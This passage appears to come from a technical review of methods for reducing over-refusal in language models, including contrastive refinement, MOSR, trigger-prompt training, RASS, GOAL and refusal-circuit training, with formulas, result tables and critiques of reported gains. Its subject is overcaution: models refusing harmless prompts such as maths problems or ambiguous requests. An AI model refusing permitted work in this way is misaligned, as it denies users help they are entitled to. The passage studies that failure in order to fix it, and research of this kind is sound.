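Lu and colleagues add a short stage, called contrastive refinement, before ordinary refusal training. They take 250 safe prompts from XSTest and 500 harmful ones from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations, and train a base model to give the two sets different hidden states at a middle layer. This stage does not teach the model to refuse.

The contrastive stage minimises *Circle loss*. Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between the hidden states of prompts *i* and *j*, let *P* be the other prompts from the same set as *i*, and let *N* be the prompts from the opposite set. With the weights Lu and colleagues use, the loss for prompt *i* simplifies to

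$$\mathcal{L}_i = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{p\in P} e^{\gamma\,[1-m-s_{ip}]_+^2}\;\sum_{n\in N} e^{\gamma\,[s_{in}-m]_+^2}\Big),$$

where $[z]_+$ is *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. They set *m* to 0.25 and γ to 16. Two prompts from the same set therefore raise the loss only while their similarity is below 0.75, and two prompts from opposite sets only while it is above 0.25.

Suppose a batch pairs the Python question with another safe prompt, at a similarity of 0.5, and with a harmful question about killing a person, at a similarity of 0.9. The exponents are 16 × 0.25² = 1 and 16 × 0.65² = 6.76, so the loss is about 7.8. If the similarity to the harmful question were 0.4, the second exponent would be 0.36 and the loss about 1.6. Training therefore pushes safe and harmful prompts apart most strongly when they are most similar. The loss reaches its minimum of about 0.7 when the similarity is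 0.75 to the safe prompt and 0.25 to the harmful one.

Lu and colleagues freeze the layers above the chosen one, so this stage can change a reply only by changing the hidden states those layers receive. The table compares the full method with ordinary refusal training and with whichever steering method answered the most prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset, either SCANS or Wang and colleagues' orthogonalised vector.

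| Model and method | Answered, OR-Bench hard subset | Safe replies to harmful prompts | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ordinary | 72% | 72% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, SCANS | 87% | 65% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, contrastive | 83% | 81% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 34% | 95% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, orthogonalised vector | 71% | 93% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, contrastive | 71% | 94% | 70% |
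| Llama-3-8B, ordinary | 59% | 93% | 61% |
| Llama-3-8B, SCANS | 86% | 88% | 60% |
| Llama-3-8B, contrastive | 85% | 91% | 59% |

Models trained with contrastive refinement answered a larger share of ambiguous prompts than models given ordinary training, by 11 to 37 percentage points. The best steering method did at least as well on that measure but kept less of the models' safety, especially in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Contrastive refinement also reduced some general ability. Llama-3-8B's score on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, fell from 45% to 39%. The refined models scored 93% to 98% on XSTest, but these are the least informative results because the models had trained on those prompts.

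All the safe prompts in the contrastive stage came from one dataset and all the harmful ones from another, so the model could have learned to tell the datasets apart by style. However, during refusal training, Qwen2.5-1.5B began refusing XSTest's harmful prompts while still answering the safe ones. This is evidence against the style explanation because XSTest's safe and harmful prompts are close edits of each other.

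Adding XSTest's safe prompts, with helpful answers, to the refusal training had much less effect than the contrastive stage. Qwen2.5-7B went from answering 34% of hard OR-Bench prompts to 53%, and Llama-3-8B's rate didn't change. But the added prompts made up only about 1% of the refusal training set, whereas the contrastive stage was devoted to separating them from harmful ones. A larger share might have worked better.

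Lu and colleagues also found that the coupling between harmful and ambiguous prompts inside the models had fallen substantially after the contrastive stage, but they measured it before refusal training began.

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, ordinary refusal training also made the model more likely to refuse everyday prompts. Surprisingly, this did not happen when contrastive refinement came first, even though that stage used no everyday prompts. Perhaps contrastive refinement gives harmful prompts their own region in the model's representations, so refusal training can tie refusal to that region and has less effect on the model's general tendency to refuse. If so, changing how the model represents prompts prevented what looked like a problem in how it decides whether to refuse.

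### Training less on harmful prompts that look harmless

In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) start with chat models that already refuse harmful requests and train them to resist disguised ones too. Such training often makes over-refusal much worse. For example, an earlier method called RB raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average over-refusal rate from 40% to 76%.

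Their method, MOSR, modifies a kind of training that pushes the hidden states of harmful exchanges away from their original directions. Harmful examples that resemble ambiguous harmless ones get less weight, so that the push does less to their harmless neighbours. If $\bar h$ is the average hidden state of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts, harmful example *i* gets the weight

$$w_i = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\cos(h_i,\bar h)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\!\big(-\cos(h_j,\bar h)/\tau\big)},$$

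where the sum runs over the batch. With τ at 1, two examples with similarities of 0.9 and 0.3 get weights of 35% and 65%. MOSR also places the opening of a harmful answer before the refusal in some training examples, so the model practises refusing with more to go on than the prompt.

The next table shows average refusal rates on three over-refusal benchmarks and average success rates for attempts to evade refusals. Each rival is the earlier method with the best average of these two rates. CB pushes harmful representations away without the new weights, and XB moves ambiguous prompts away from the region associated with refusal.

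| Model and version | Harmless prompts refused | Successful evasion attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, original | 40.3% | 13.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CB | 45.2% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MOSR | 25.4% | 8.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, original | 13.5% | 46.1% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, XB | 27.4% | 11.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, MOSR | 21.0% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, original | 15.1% | 18.1% |
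| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, XB | 15.0% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MOSR | 14.8% | 17.1% |

Only Llama clearly improved on both safety and refusals of harmless prompts. Mistral became far safer but refused more harmless prompts than before, though fewer than with the rival method. Qwen barely changed. Across six general tests of Llama and Mistral, the largest drop was 2.4 points, for Mistral on HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference.

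Part of the gain may come from weaker training overall. In the published formula, the weights in a batch add up to 1, whereas the unweighted version in effect gives every example a weight of 1. With four examples in a batch, weighting makes the total training signal four times weaker as well as redistributing it. Mistral's results fit this explanation. Zhang and colleagues set τ to 4 for that model, which would weight the two examples above almost equally, at 46% and 54%. Weighting alone still cut refusals on OR-Bench from 50% to 30%, but successful attacks on HarmBench rose from 11% to 26%. Llama's results are harder to explain this way. With τ at 1, its OR-Bench refusals fell from 75% to 58%, and successful HarmBench attacks also fell, from 12% to 7%.

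Zhang and colleagues measured the distance between ambiguous and ordinary safe prompts at each layer of the trained Llama and Mistral models. The distance was smaller after training with MOSR than after the same training without its changes. If they used the last token of the prompt, as in their other measurements, the distance might shrink in any model that refused fewer ambiguous prompts, because prompts group at that token by whether the model will refuse them.

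### Answering the harmless part of a harmful prompt

If harmless wording has become a cue for refusal, the training data should pair that wording with helpful answers. Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 ordinary instructions with 248 of their trigger prompts, such as the lawful request about a filing cabinet, each with an answer. The table shows the results for the Llama 3 variant used in their trigger experiments.

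| Test | Before training | Refusals and ordinary instructions | Refusals and answered triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Maths problems refused (GSM8K) | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Hard OR-Bench prompts refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful prompts answered (SorryBench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

A much smaller dataset prevented most of the damage, with a modest loss of safety. Results were similar for a Qwen2.5 variant. When reinforcement learning replaced imitation, the Llama 3 variant's refusals on OR-Bench were 57% with trigger prompts and 98% with ordinary instructions, but the loss of safety was larger, with harmful answers on SorryBench rising from 8% to 25%. In Xue and colleagues' results for the imitation experiment on Llama 3, refusals were above the original level on all five over-refusal tests, although they write that their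 data brought refusals below that level.

Ordinary instructions are a weak baseline, and the comparison includes no steering or contrastive method. The maths problems test only whether the model refuses, so the results don't show whether it kept its general ability.

Training a model to answer requests about filing cabinets nearly eliminated its refusals of arithmetic, which trigger words don't easily explain. The reason may be that the ordinary instructions differ in style from the harmful prompts. A model trained on both could learn to answer anything written like the instruction dataset and refuse everything else, including maths problems from another source. Trigger prompts share much of the harmful prompts' wording, so a model trained to answer them has to rely on the harmful part to tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

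Subject matter may still have an effect. When Xue and colleagues trained on their looser rewordings of the triggers, refusals of everyday requests rose from 21% to between 55% and 60%, while harmful answers fell from 8% to about 4%. The looser versions may also resemble harmful prompts less in style, so this result doesn't separate the effect of subject from that of style. Rewriting ordinary instructions in the style of the harmful prompts, without their subjects, would separate the two.

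### Choosing prompts by their hidden states

RASS, a method from Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, also adds answered prompts but selects them using the model's own hidden states. A language model writes harmful prompts and rewrites each one into harmless versions. The researchers then compute a direction *v* from the average harmful prompt to the average harmless prompt that several models refuse. A rewrite *x* of the harmful prompt $x_0$ gets the score

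$$\text{score}(x) = \cos\big(h(x)-h(x_0),\; v\big),$$

computed after reducing the hidden states to a few dimensions. The highest-scoring rewrites should lie near the model's boundary between answering and refusing.

Cosine similarity ignores distance, so a rewrite that moves in the right direction but goes far past the boundary could still get a perfect score. The selection still finds difficult prompts for some models. Llama-2-7B refused 61% of the selected English prompts but 6% of the pool they came from. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model refused about 2% of each set.

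Pan and colleagues then used the selected prompts for preference training with DPO. On about 1,000 hard OR-Bench prompts, Llama 2's refusal rate fell from 76.5% to 73.8%, and Qwen2.5's fell from 52.3% to 49.5%. Training on randomly chosen ambiguous prompts produced about half of each drop, lowering the rates to 75.1% and 50.8%. The paper reports relative improvements of 3.6% and 5.4%, but both drops are less than three percentage points. Its main results don't include safety or general-ability scores after training, so the models might have refused less because they had become more willing to answer any prompt, including harmful ones.

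### Limiting what the updates can do

Chen and colleagues blame over-refusal partly on gradients. Their method, GOAL, trains on 200 harmful prompts with refusals, 200 ordinary prompts with answers, and 100 ambiguous prompts with answers. It leaves the harmful and ordinary gradients alone. From the gradient *g* of each ambiguous prompt, it removes the part that lies along the ten strongest directions of the harmful gradients:

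$$\tilde g = g - VV^\top g,$$

where the columns of *V* are those ten directions, each of length 1.

Removing part of a helpful update can make it reduce refusal more. In the earlier two-weight example, the harmful gradient was (1, 0), and the gradients for answering and refusing the harmless prompt were (0.2, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.1). The first component of the answering gradient encouraged refusal more than it encouraged an answer. Projection leaves (0, 0.5), so a training step lowers the refusal margin by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.02 instead of 0.008. Offsetting the effect of one step on harmful prompts then takes three of these steps rather than seven or eight.

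Projection helps only when the removed part favours refusal. Chen and colleagues found that this held for 70% to 76% of new ambiguous prompts. For the others, a projected step discourages refusal less than an ordinary one.

GOAL also applies a version of Circle loss to harmful and ambiguous prompts, at the last token and the final layer. The table shows the share of hard OR-Bench prompts each model answered. ACTOR, the strongest of the other methods on this test, fine-tunes one layer to suppress the activity that triggers refusals.

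| Training | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-2-13B-Chat | Gemma-7B-it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5% | 20.0% | 62.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, same data | 66.0% | 59.0% | 58.1% |
| ACTOR | 74.9% | 64.0% | 70.7% |
| Contrastive loss only | 69.0% | 66.0% | 64.0% |
| Projection only | 72.0% | 70.0% | 66.0% |
| GOAL (both) | 77.0% | 73.0% | 70.1% |

GOAL's headline improvement of 14.03% is its relative gain over ACTOR on the 13B model, or nine percentage points. GOAL gained two points over ACTOR on the 7B model and was slightly behind it on Gemma. Safety remained high on two sets of harmful prompts. On JailbreakBench, GOAL's safety score was 96% or 97% for all three models, and Gemma's score rose from 90%. No general-ability score fell by more than one point.

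In both Llama models, however, most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning on the same 500 examples. Llama-2-7B-Chat's average refusal margin fell by 0.308 with ordinary fine-tuning, and projection lowered it by only another 0.025. A fifth of the examples were ambiguous prompts paired with answers, which may be why ordinary fine-tuning worked much better here than the 1% addition in Lu and colleagues' experiments.

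Chen and colleagues also independently tested contrastive refinement on these models. It beat ordinary fine-tuning on OR-Bench by three to seven points, but it lowered Llama-2-13B-Chat's score on OpenBookQA from 35.4% to 30.8%. Lu and colleagues had found a similar drop in Llama-3-8B.

Yu and colleagues restrict updates more tightly. Their method, Safety Circuit Alignment, trains only the weights in one of the small refusal circuits they had found. They tested it on three models with supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Compared with ordinary versions of each, it reduced refusals of harmless queries by an average of 58.44%.

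That figure is almost certainly a relative reduction. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each refused less than 30% of XSTest's safe prompts, so neither rate could fall by 58 percentage points. A relative reduction of that size would lower Llama's rate from 18.8% to about 7.8%.

The safety gains also look smaller in percentage points than in relative terms. The average success rate of harmful requests fell by 2.29 points (a 44% relative reduction) with supervised fine-tuning and by 6.47 points (75%) with DPO. The models kept 99.58% of their original general ability on average.

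Training fewer weights might reduce side effects regardless of which weights are chosen, so Yu and colleagues also trained random circuits of the same size. Training the refusal circuit worked better than training these random circuits, and better than a method that trains individual safety neurons. Exactly which components the refusal circuit includes may matter less, since separate searches of one model had found very different circuits that could all produce refusals.

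### Why the gains don't identify the cause

Remedies based on different diagnoses all reduced over-refusal, as we would expect if training can compensate for a fault in one part of a model by changing another. In the toy model's shortcut case, the word "kill" raises the Python question's total from 1 to 6, just past the threshold of 5. A contrastive loss that lowered the harm score from 1 to −1 would bring the total down to 4 and get the question answered, even though the shortcut, not the harm score, caused the refusal.

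Some results suggest that a higher refusal threshold is not the whole explanation. Contrastive refinement improved replies to both harmful and harmless prompts in Qwen2.5-1.5B compared with ordinary training, and GOAL did the same in Gemma. These models must have become better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart, either by reading them more accurately or by relying less on misleading words. A weaker tendency to refuse more easily explains the trigger data and MOSR's results on Mistral, where mistaken refusals fell but harmful answers rose.

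Even that inference depends on which harmful prompts were tested. Zhang and colleagues used many kinds of disguised request, but the safety scores for contrastive refinement and GOAL come mostly from plainly worded harmful requests. A model may still refuse those after its threshold for refusing has risen, so the scores could fail to detect the change, as happened in Goyal and Daumé's steering tests.

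GOAL's results by layer suggest, but don't establish, that over-refusal isn't confined to a model's last layers. When Chen and colleagues trained only the middle layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat (12 to 22), the model answered 77% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, compared with 62% when they trained the early layers and 56% when they trained the late layers. If over-refusal arose only in the last layers, training those layers should have corrected it easily. But the layers where training works best may not be the ones where over-refusal begins.

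Measurements inside the trained models could help show whether training changes how they read prompts, but few of these studies made them. Yu, Xue, Pan and their colleagues report gains only in behaviour. Lu and colleagues measured coupling after the contrastive stage, and Zhang and colleagues measured distances between prompts after training. Chen and colleagues plotted hidden states in two dimensions and found harmful and ambiguous prompts more clearly separated after GOAL. That separation is weak evidence that the model reads prompts better, because GOAL's loss directly rewards it at the last token of the final layer, just before the model generates its first word.

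A better test would use a model whose over-refusal has a known cause. Kim and Kim made a model more likely to refuse harmless prompts containing "kill" by pairing that word with stock refusals in training. Researchers could apply contrastive refinement, trigger data and gradient projection to separate copies of that model. For each copy, they could measure where the Python question's activation at the last token of the instruction falls between the averages for harmless and harmful prompts. If contrastive refinement stopped the refusals by moving the question towards the harmless average, while trigger data stopped them without moving it, both remedies would have worked on the same shortcut. Success with either one on an ordinary chat model would then be weak evidence about what caused its over-refusal.
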